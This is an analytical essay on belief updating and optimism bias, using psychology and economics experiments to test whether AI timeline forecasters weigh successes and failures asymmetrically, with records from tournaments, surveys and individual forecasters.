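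Markus Möbius and colleagues tracked 656 students who had taken an intelligence test. Each student repeatedly estimated the chance of having scored in the top half, and between estimates received a signal that was correct three times in four. The students revised their estimates by only about 35 percent as much as Bayes' rule required, and by about 15 percent more after good signals than after bad ones. Under Bayes' rule, a student who began at 50 percent would move to 75 after a good signal or 25 after a bad one. With these average biases, the student would move to about 59 or 42. The asymmetry was small compared with the overall underreaction, which economists call conservatism.

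The researchers followed each update because a group can hold lopsided beliefs without any bias. Suppose half of all drivers are safe and never crash, and half of the unsafe drivers have crashed. Three quarters of drivers then have clean records, and each of them should think it two-thirds likely that they are safe. Most drivers would correctly believe they are probably safe, although only half of all drivers are.

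### How unbiased people can look optimistic

In 2016 Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Geoffrey Bird, Caroline Catmur and Ulrike Hahn argued that the misfortune experiments would find optimism even in perfectly rational people. *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) gives their short version of the argument. Someone whose estimate falls from 45 to 30 percent has cut the risk by a third, while someone whose estimate rises from 15 to 30 percent has doubled it. The method treats these changes as equal because both are 15 points. The odds change by a factor of about 1.9 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second.

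Personal knowledge makes the problem worse. Suppose four women have the same healthy habits, which halve their odds of an illness compared with the average person. The true average risk is 30 percent. Each woman guesses the average, correctly works out her own risk from that guess, and recalculates when she learns the true figure. All four end up estimating their own risk at 18 percent.

| Guess at the average | First estimate of own risk | How the method counts the news | Movement towards 30% |
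|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Bad | 12 points |
| 20% | 11% | Bad | 7 points |
| 40% | 25% | Bad | −7 points |
| 50% | 33% | Good | 16 points |

The third woman learns that the illness is rarer than she thought, so she rightly lowers her estimate. But the method compares the average, 30, with her estimate for herself, 25, so it counts the news as bad and her revision as a move in the wrong direction. The women move 4 points on average after "bad" news and 16 after "good" news, even though all four follow Bayes' rule exactly.

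If the women's habits had doubled their odds instead, the same four guesses would have made them look pessimistic, with an average movement of 28 points after bad news and 6 after good news.

When people estimate their chances of rare pleasant events, the same arithmetic should produce larger downward revisions than upward ones. Downward revisions here are responses to bad news, so people should look pessimistic, which we would not expect if they had a real optimism bias. Shah and colleagues reported finding this pattern.

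### Whether the artefact explains the experiments

Garrett and Sharot (2017) answered each part of the criticism in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They agreed that the method can misclassify news, but noted that two earlier studies had asked participants to guess the average person's risk as well as their own. Classifying the news by the guess of the average would put the third woman in the right group and shrink the gap in the example from 16 against 4 to about 12 against 9. In the two studies, few trials changed category and the bias remained.

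They also objected to the numbers in a simulation by Shah and colleagues. In 93 percent of the simulated cases, a person's circumstances made the misfortune less likely than average, with a mean likelihood ratio of 0.70. In data from Garrett and Sharot's own participants, the mean was 1.12, not clearly different from 1. When the ratio is 1, a person's own estimate equals her guess at the average, and the artefact in the table disappears.

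A mean near 1 is weaker reassurance than it seems, though, because ratios of one half and two are equally strong in opposite directions but average 1.25. A group with a mean of 1.12 could therefore include many people whose circumstances favour them. A more direct test is to calculate how far each person should have moved under Bayes' rule. Garrett and Sharot did this for 32 earlier participants and found that people departed further from it after bad news than after good.

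The pleasant events raised different problems. Shah and colleagues used real statistics for misfortunes but invented them for pleasant events, some of which were nearly certain to happen, such as ever going to a friend's birthday party. Most of the averages were also well below 50 percent, which leaves more room for estimates to be too high than too low. Garrett and Sharot ran 1,000 simulated experiments in which a computer picked first estimates at random and moved each a random distance towards the average. With Shah and colleagues' averages, the simulated people looked optimistic about misfortunes and pessimistic about pleasant events every time. With averages centred on 50 percent, a significant difference appeared in only 5 percent of runs, the rate expected by chance.

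Garrett and Sharot then surveyed people about everyday events in the previous month, used their answers as the averages, and asked new participants about the month ahead. They found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events. The simulation supports their choice of events, but it also confirms the critics' main point that carelessly chosen averages can create an optimism bias from random numbers.

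The two sides next tested events that people neither want nor fear, where optimism can't explain an asymmetry. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported an asymmetry from three experiments with 300 participants, but noted that the results varied across samples and statistical techniques. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, replied that the combined analysis had left out a fourth experiment with 200 people. When they included it, three of four supplementary analyses no longer showed a statistically significant asymmetry. But their p-values were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so these analyses are poor evidence that there was no asymmetry.

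Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment in which 100 people estimated how likely they were to experience events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Their main analysis found no difference between upward and downward revisions. Of the other techniques they tried, two found that people responded more to learning that an event was more likely than expected, and one found the opposite. They concluded that the earlier result had failed to replicate. The experiment also supports Burton and colleagues' complaint that the result can depend on which technique researchers choose.

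### When only money is at stake

The economists' designs avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter knows exactly how informative each signal is. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, uses a formula from Möbius and colleagues that can be written with odds:

new odds = (old odds)^δ × (likelihood ratio)^γ

Bayes' rule is the case where δ and γ are both 1. Someone with a γ below 1 responds too little to evidence, and a person updates optimistically if their γ is higher for good news than for bad. The woman waiting for a parcel had a γ of 1 for the encouraging website but about 0.32 for the empty doorstep, when she multiplied her odds by 0.8 instead of 0.5. People with a δ above 1 drift further towards whatever they already thought more likely, which is a form of confirmation bias.

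In Barron's experiment, participants judged which of two hidden states was true. He told them the starting probability, which ranged from one sixth to five sixths, and then gave them a series of signals. Some participants would earn the same whichever state was true, while others would get a larger bonus for one of them. Barron could therefore compare people who had the same evidence but different financial stakes in the answer. He also corrected for hedging, since someone who will be paid more if a state is true might understate her belief in it to insure against its being false.

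He found no asymmetry. On average, participants updated close to Bayes' rule. Individuals differed a good deal, but there was no sizeable group of optimistic updaters. In a 2019 study, Alexander Coutts compared evidence about people's own performance, about events that would earn them money and about events they had no stake in. His participants updated in much the same way in all three settings and, if anything, gave more weight to bad news. Hope is unlikely to explain a bias that appears even when people have no stake in the answer.

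In this research, the evidence for conservatism, or revising beliefs too little, has held up better than the evidence for optimism. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people's revisions with Bayes' rule and found that they were generally too small. This matters for LGS's charge about self-driving cars, because someone who barely revises her forecast after a broken promise may be ignoring bad news in particular or may respond that weakly to any news. We could tell which only by seeing how much she revises after an equally strong success.

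### Low mood and threat

Research since 2025 has not settled the dispute, but some of it concerns who might show a bias and in which direction. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) simulated agents with different degrees of built-in optimism. The more optimistic agents learned more from good news, and the pessimistic ones more from bad. An earlier comparison of 14 healthy people with 15 who had depression found a similar result. The model shows that a single trait could produce both patterns. It was judged partly by its fit to results from the misfortune task, so it can't show that those results are free of the artefact.

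Psychologists have also debated whether depressed people are pessimistic or have merely lost the rosy view that healthy people hold, an idea called depressive realism. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* sets out the case for depressive realism, citing evidence that depressed people judge their own performance more accurately. By contrast, *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026), a news article on a newer study, reports that participants with symptoms of depression were too pessimistic about pleasant events in their future.

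Fear could remove the usual preference for good news. In 2018 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and others reported that this preference vanished when people felt threatened, both among laboratory participants who had been made anxious and among firefighters on duty. Anxious participants took in bad news better than calm ones did. If the result holds, it suggests that people who are frightened of AI may not discount alarming news in the usual way.

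### What the experiments predict about AI

In most of these experiments, the people who updated asymmetrically were judging their own prospects or qualities. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found that people favoured good news about their own risks even after accounting for their earlier beliefs. They also seemed to favour good news about risks to the population, but their earlier beliefs could explain that. The year in which AI wins an olympiad medal is a fact about the world, so even the defenders of optimistic updating give little reason to expect the bias there. It might still appear if a forecaster feels that the date will decide her job, her savings or how long she lives.

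People may also disagree about which news is good. An investor or a patient hoping for new medicines may welcome a breakthrough, while someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may dread it. If both believe what they want to believe, the first group will give too much weight to successes and the second too much to failures. Hope would then shorten the first group's timelines and lengthen the second's.

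Wishful thinking does not easily explain LGS's complaint. LGS was criticising LessWrong users, many of whom fear what AI will do, and wishful thinking should make those users welcome each failed demonstration as good news. For them to ignore failures, as LGS claimed, something else would have to outweigh their wishes, possibly alarm or commitment to an earlier forecast.

| Explanation | Someone who hopes AI will come soon | Someone who fears AI will come soon |
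|---|---|---|
| Believing what one wants | Gives too much weight to successes | Gives too much weight to failures |
| Alertness to threats | No clear prediction | Gives too much weight to successes |
| Defending a public forecast of early AI | Gives too much weight to successes | Gives too much weight to successes |
| Defending a public forecast of late AI | Gives too much weight to failures | Gives too much weight to failures |

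The last two rows may matter more than the first. A researcher who has warned for years that AI is close may be frightened by a breakthrough but still take some satisfaction in having been right. A sceptic who would love AI to cure diseases may take similar satisfaction when a model fails. Either can protect their record by arguing that a forecast was "almost right".

### Who gains from short timelines

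Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that social pressure influences AI forecasts in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that claims that AI is near attract money and attention, and that people in the field discourage public criticism of them. She compared this to earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI that ended in disappointment.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected in the comments that Taylor had described the pressures on only one side. He argued that one could write a similar essay about the biases that lead people to support the Democratic Party, and readers would learn nothing from it about whether Republicans were any less biased. In Bayesian terms, if a writer could find equally persuasive examples whichever way the overall bias ran, the examples have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers shouldn't update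 on them.

Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay about pressure towards long timelines without lying. She compared her essay to a case in court, where judges hear both sides and some cases are stronger than others. She conceded that she could not prove that no equally strong case existed for the other side, but pointed out that finding one would not remove the pressures she had described.

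Both were partly right. Taylor's examples are evidence that some people have reasons to announce early dates, but they don't show the net effect, because others have reasons to announce late ones. A professor may fear ridicule for predicting something that sounds like science fiction, and a company may prefer to describe its products as ordinary software to avoid regulation. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Such a survey would measure the pressure on what they say, though they might privately believe something else.

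Such pressure also would not necessarily produce asymmetric updating. A company that always announces a date two years earlier than it expects is misleading the public, but its announced dates could still move by the right amount after each success and failure. The pressure would have to be stronger after one kind of news than the other. This could happen if, for example, raising money is easiest just after a breakthrough and executives avoid discussing dates after a delay.

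### Fear and loyalty on LessWrong

In March 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a new trend that people disagree about. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to estimate the task length at which an AI would fail half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. A month of work is about 167 hours, a little over seven doublings from one hour, so the trend would reach month-long tasks in just over four years.

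As with Anna and Ben, the right response depended on what the reader had expected. Someone who had assumed a doubling every year would have expected month-long tasks in more than seven years and should have moved their date earlier, while someone who had assumed a doubling every four months would have expected them in two and a half years and should have moved their date later. Readers also disagreed about whether success on tidy, well-defined tasks would carry over to ordinary jobs.

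Disagreements over timelines had also become personal. In one LessWrong exchange, a writer was surprised that apparently no one else was making a point that seemed obvious, and wondered what this meant for how the group formed its beliefs. A reader replied that views on timelines had come to divide people as politics does, and that fear reinforced itself in a closely connected community. The reader added that it was hard to argue calmly about dates with someone who thought everyone might die within two years. The writer agreed that the original post had been too combative. Their experience makes social pressure a plausible reason why few people object, but objections would also be rare if most readers had considered the point and found it weak.

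*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, goes further and suggests that some of the fear may come from emotional pain unrelated to AI. It compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. The author expected people to say in 2028 that their timelines had been slightly too short but that artificial general intelligence was still "just around the corner". To guard against this, the post asks readers to agree in advance to reconsider their focus on doom if the world still looks much the same by then.

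The first reply objected that an uneventful 2028 would hardly contradict most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines, because they thought AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and a 60 percent chance by 2035. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, her chance for 2035 should fall to 50 percent, which is a real change but not a reason to abandon the forecast. Like the searcher who had opened seven empty drawers, she could also correctly believe that the chance in the coming year was higher than ever, and with it the danger. The emotional theory would gain support only if she refused to lower the 60 percent. The author concedes that the theory is hard to test and asks readers to work out beforehand what would count against it.

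Loyalty can also work against AI. Terence Tao has described one crowd that wants to see AI succeed and another that wants to dismiss whatever it does. Both can find support in the same announcement, since a proof may be correct and also depend on an old paper that the model found. People who spend their time in one crowd may see a selection of evidence as one-sided as the one participants saw in Enke's experiment.

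### A test nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured whether people who follow AI weigh good and bad news about it differently. Existing experiments suggest a way to measure this. Researchers would first ask participants whether they hope or fear that AI will come soon, and what they have predicted in public. They would then ask for the probability that AI will reach some milestone, and how likely several possible test results would be if the milestone were near and if it were not. Finally, they would show participants a real result and ask for the milestone's probability again.

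Suppose a participant starts at 50 percent, and her own figures imply a likelihood ratio of 2 for a success and one half for a failure. She should move to 67 percent after a success and 33 percent after a failure. If she would move to 67 after a success but only to 40 after a failure, her γ is 1 for successes and about 0.58 for failures. Comparing these weights between hopeful and fearful participants would separate wishful thinking from alarm, and comparing participants with and without a public forecast would test whether they were defending their record. Half of the participants could answer anonymously and half under their own names, because a forecaster who updates correctly in private may still post only the successes.

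## What forecasting records show about the direction of error

Nobody has run that experiment, but asymmetric updating should leave two traces in published forecasts. If forecasters give successes too much weight and failures too little, AI will tend to reach milestones later than they predicted. Their corrections will also be predictable, since they will have to push each date back when it passes without the milestone.

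Forecasts can be too late even when the forecaster has this bias, because a person who starts out far too pessimistic about AI progress can exaggerate every success and still not move the predicted date early enough.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on a subject such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

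| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (school contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than either group expected on all four questions, which is the opposite of what LGS's complaint predicts. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a general improvement in language models would make all four more likely, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise.

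The tournament opened four months after OpenAI announced its olympiad prover. The experts gave 8.6 percent, close to the 8 percent that Paul Christiano gave at the time. The superforecasters gave only 2.3 percent, so the announcement can't have raised their forecast by much.

Participants also had recent evidence of unexpectedly fast progress on two of the other benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in July 2022 that he and "the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on both. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reproduces his remark. Participants could have learned from the same surprise, but their forecasts for those benchmarks were still too low. This suggests that they reacted too little to success, though we would need their forecasts from before the surprise to be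 sure.

The forecasters' pessimism about AI did not extend to climate technology, where they expected too much progress. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect optimism about their own fields. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

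Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate on average than a simple rule that extended the current trend, even though extending a trend can mislead, as the olympiad scores showed.

### A survey of people who expected AI soon

LGS was complaining about people who take AI's prospects seriously, and superforecasters are a poor match for that group. The respondents to a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 are a closer match. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

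The respondents predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
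| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

RE-Bench measures how far an AI can improve the starting code for a set of research problems. A score of 1 is the level human experts reached. The respondents expected a gain of about half a point, and the actual gain was slightly larger. The result came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, so a stronger model might have made the forecast look too low.

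On SWE-bench Verified they expected a gain of 16 points, but the score rose by only 9. Their arguments resembled the step from a gain to a trend that Hubert Dreyfus warned about. Some said that companies were working hard to raise this score, and others that scores tend to rise quickly once they begin to climb. Epoch AI thought the arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score stopped where it did. It doubted that faulty questions were to blame, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and reported that at least 59 percent had flawed tests. Those flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so they may explain some of the shortfall.

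The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because many respondents expected companies to withhold high scores in computer security to avoid scrutiny. The companies published them anyway. Readers who correct for missing results can overcorrect and, as in this case, underestimate AI capabilities.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. AI Digest had given respondents an OpenAI revenue figure that was already months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even the more optimistic respondents, who expected revenue to triple, would have forecast only $19 billion if they had started from an up-to-date figure.

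Five of the seven median forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. One year may also be too short to detect a bias that adds a little to the forecast with each piece of news, because the effect would need time to build up.

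The FrontierMath forecasts are a rare record of how a group revised its expectations after a success. In December 2024, soon after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to about 25 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the news, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered after. Respondents were right to raise the forecast, but the increase was about a third too large. Epoch AI's analysis says its writer had considered a score of 75 percent reasonable and thinks he made the same mistake.

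The news itself may explain part of the overshoot, since o3 scored only about 19 percent in Epoch AI's own tests. Even so, this is the clearest case in these records of people giving a success too much weight. It can't show asymmetry, because nobody recorded how much the same people would have updated after an equally surprising failure.

### Lifland's changing median

A series of forecasts from one person tests updating more directly than accuracy does. Lifland has published such a series for AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives the year by which he thought there was a 50 percent chance of AGI. The entries up to January 2026 come from his own list, and the last two from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

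| Date of forecast | Median | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought people in AI safety leaned towards short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Not sure; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and high RE-Bench scores |
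| April 2025 | 2031 | Finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in programming |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating when AI will automate programming |

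"Downlift" presumably refers to METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Lifland counted that disappointing result, but he also changed his forecast in July because of mistakes in his own model, which a critic had helped to find. His move to 2035 also came from better modelling rather than from an AI's failure. The table therefore contradicts the claim that nobody lengthens a timeline, but it gives only one clear example of a forecaster who moved later because AI had disappointed him, which is what LGS was looking for.

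Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and Lifland's co-author on *AI 2027*, had kept his median forecast for AGI at 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland had helped develop, though he suspected that slowing gains from larger models had made him more willing to accept it. By that November he was saying "around 2030", because events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

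In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland compared events with the scenario they had published in April 2025 and estimated that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of its pace. This gap is not necessarily evidence of hype, because the scenario described an early possibility. When they published it, both expected the world to move more slowly, with Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031.

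Newspapers covered the shift to later dates. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project objected that several such articles compared the year the authors had once thought most likely with their current median, which exaggerated the change.

The April 2026 update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", then moved both medians for AGI about 18 months earlier. METR's measurements suggested that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as previously assumed. The August figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones because they are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. That change alone would tend to make the dates earlier.

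### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives probabilities rather than medians, so readers can calculate how much weight he gave each batch of news. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent.

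Greenblatt did this in a year of rapid progress. He estimated that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Someone comparing 2025 with earlier years would have shortened their timeline, but Greenblatt was comparing it with his own expectations. He had thought it quite possible that AI would already be handling eight-hour tasks by that summer.

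One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or might have wanted to avoid alarming the public while it built something better. LGS thought people always made excuses like these for AI. They were reasonable guesses about GPT-5, but Greenblatt's argument rested mostly on the trend over the whole year, which they don't explain.

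In early 2026 he changed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26 percent. Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when it could easily check its own work. He also listed counterevidence, including AI's poor judgement on research projects, which was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

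His odds were 1 to 3 at the start of 2025, fell to 3 to 17, and then rose to about 1 to 3 again. These changes imply a likelihood ratio of 0.53 for the bad news and about 2 for the good news, so he gave the disappointment almost exactly as much weight as the later success. Whether the two were equally strong evidence is a matter of judgement, and he describes his figures as unstable.

### A crowd that moved later

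The combined Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI", a modest version of AGI defined by a short list of tests, also moved later. In August 2025 the median was April 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The later date is still well before 2041, which Lifland forecast in 2020 for the same milestone.

The passing of time alone could explain much of this shift. Suppose forecasters in August 2025 thought the milestone had the same chance of arriving in each month, given that it had not already arrived. Their median of April 2027 was 20 months away. After 11 months without the milestone, their median should still be 20 months away, in March 2028. The remaining five months would have to come from something else, such as disappointing results or a change in who was forecasting. If they had instead expected the milestone to arrive close to April 2027, time alone would have moved the median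 less, and disappointment would have to explain more.

On either assumption, the crowd moved its forecast later because a year had passed without the milestone, something LGS said people don't do. During the same period, several of the best-known individual forecasters were becoming more optimistic again.

### Updates one can see coming

Before 2025, though, almost every change Lifland and Kokotajlo recorded was towards an earlier date. If a forecaster can see that each new model makes her forecast earlier, it seems she should make it earlier now.

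Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, examined this problem in 2023, using his own probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. He had noticed that people became more worried each time a company released an impressive model, even when they had expected an impressive model. He called this predictable updating. It isn't always a mistake, because a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall, as with the forecaster waiting for three new models. But conservation of expected evidence limits how far a person can expect to rise:

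chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size ≤ 1 ÷ x

A forecaster should not think it more than 50 percent likely that her probability will double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will grow tenfold. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she is at 5 percent and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will later be at 10 percent, those cases alone contribute 6 percentage points to that average, which is more than her current 5.

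Carlsmith thought he had broken this rule. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65 percent. These figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8 percent if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing such a machine, he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He suspected he had accepted the idea of advanced AI intellectually without really expecting to meet it, so each new model surprised him even though he had predicted it.

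This could produce the behaviour LGS saw even in someone who doesn't ignore failures. She predicts progress in the abstract, underrates what it will mean, and shortens her timeline when it appears. But the two explanations imply opposite errors. A person who ignores failures will predict dates that are too early, while a person who doesn't take expected progress seriously until she sees it will start with dates that are too late. The results of the 2022 tournament fit Carlsmith's explanation better.

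Some LessWrong users respond to such trends by telling people to "just update all the way", meaning that someone whose beliefs keep moving in one direction should jump to where they are heading. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replies that a slow, steady rise in someone's estimate can be correct. Someone who thinks researchers may solve the problem of making AI safe at any moment should worry slightly more each month without a solution, and much less as soon as one is found. She shouldn't jump to the end of the trend, because a solution might still come.

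Lifland's record shows how badly the advice can fail. Between July 2022 and April 2025, his median forecast for AGI moved from 2050 to 2031, almost seven years earlier per year. At that rate, it would have reached the current date in early 2026, so updating all the way in April 2025 would have meant concluding that AGI was less than a year away. In January 2026, he put it nine years away.

A commenter on the post added that a steady trend may mean someone is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance, and three colleagues tell her that they have shortened their timelines. If each had a separate reason with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her forecast should rise to 46 percent. If all three were reacting to the same demonstration, it should rise only to 27 percent. If she had already reached 46 percent in that second case, she should go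 back down to 27, and following the trend upward would increase her error. Lifland's change in mid-2024 may have involved the same double counting, since it came partly from the people around him.

### A test based on movement

The rule that limits rises in a forecast also limits how often it should swing back and forth. A forecaster at 20 percent who follows the rule has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30, and from 30 she has at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20. Her chance of making ten such round trips is therefore below half a percent. A forecaster who keeps changing her mind without getting closer to an answer is probably doing something wrong, whatever the news was.

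In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing how strong any piece of evidence was. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, movement and the fall in uncertainty must be equal on average.

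Suppose a forecaster's probability that AI will reach some milestone this year starts at 30 percent, moves to 50, 30, 60 and then 40, and falls to zero when the year ends without AI reaching it.

movement = 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.37

fall in uncertainty = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0 = 0.21

Her forecast moved 76 percent more than her starting uncertainty justified. One such series proves little, because a careful forecaster sometimes gets contradictory news. If her forecasts showed this much excess movement on dozens of questions, she would be reacting too strongly to each new report or forgetting the earlier ones. Too little movement would suggest that she was reacting too weakly or clinging to her first opinion.

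The example of the forecaster with three models illustrates the averages. The milestone will happen only if all three models improve. She initially gives it a 51 percent chance, so her uncertainty is 0.25.

| What happens | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| All three models improve | 51% | 0.08 |
| The first disappoints | 20% | 0.26 |
| The second disappoints | 16% | 0.43 |
| The third disappoints | 13% | 0.68 |

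In the most likely case she moves much less than 0.25, and in the others she moves more. The average of the four figures, weighted by probability, is 0.25. Someone who saw only her steady climb to certainty could not tell from this test that she had done anything wrong.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20 percent more than they should have, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In betting markets on sports, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal. A willingness to lengthen a timeline is therefore not by itself a sign of good updating. If AI forecasters resemble the geopolitical ones, some of the reversals in Greenblatt's and Lifland's records could be overreactions, first to a disappointing summer and then to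 an impressive winter.

The test is poorly suited to LGS's complaint, however. If a probability moves from p to q in one step, expanding the squares gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

Suppose a bias towards successes adds 5 points to someone's forecast. If she is at 20 percent, the formula gives +0.03, which looks like too much movement. If she is at 80 percent, it gives −0.03, which looks like too little. These errors can cancel over a set of questions that includes both, and at exactly 50 percent the test does not detect the bias. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one answer. The simplest is to average all the changes in people's forecasts over many unrelated questions. The average should be close to zero, and a clear lean towards "AI will reach the milestone" would support LGS.

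It is unclear whether anyone has run the movement test on AI forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin used it on geopolitics, baseball and sports betting. The test needs probabilities for a claim that is either true or false, so it doesn't work on Lifland's medians, which are dates. A date has no fixed scale, so a careful forecaster could in principle move hers by decades and back again. Greenblatt's figures are probabilities, but there are too few of them. His movement from 25 to 15 to 26 percent adds up to 0.02, and Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test on a set of forecasts with a total below 3. Reaching that total would take about 135 records like his. A site such as Metaculus, which stores its users' past forecasts on many questions, is a more likely source.

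Later work suggests another reason why good and bad news might have unequal effects. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. When a success is very likely, its arrival is weak evidence and its absence is strong evidence. People with this habit would overreact to each expected release and underreact to a missing one, as LGS said, even if they had no preference for good news about AI. When a success is unlikely, as IMO gold seemed in 2022, they would overreact to each failed attempt and underreact to the eventual medal. The direction of the error would then depend on what people expected, and a forecaster could lean towards hype on some milestones and towards doubt on others.

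### Who is missing from the records

The forecasters in these records differ from the people LGS had in mind. Tournament forecasters write down a number, know that someone will score it, and in the 2022 tournament could earn rewards for accuracy. Florian Zimmermann found that such rewards reduce the tendency to forget bad news. A commenter who reads about a new model and says AGI is coming faster than expected isn't scored and usually has no earlier written estimate to compare with the news.

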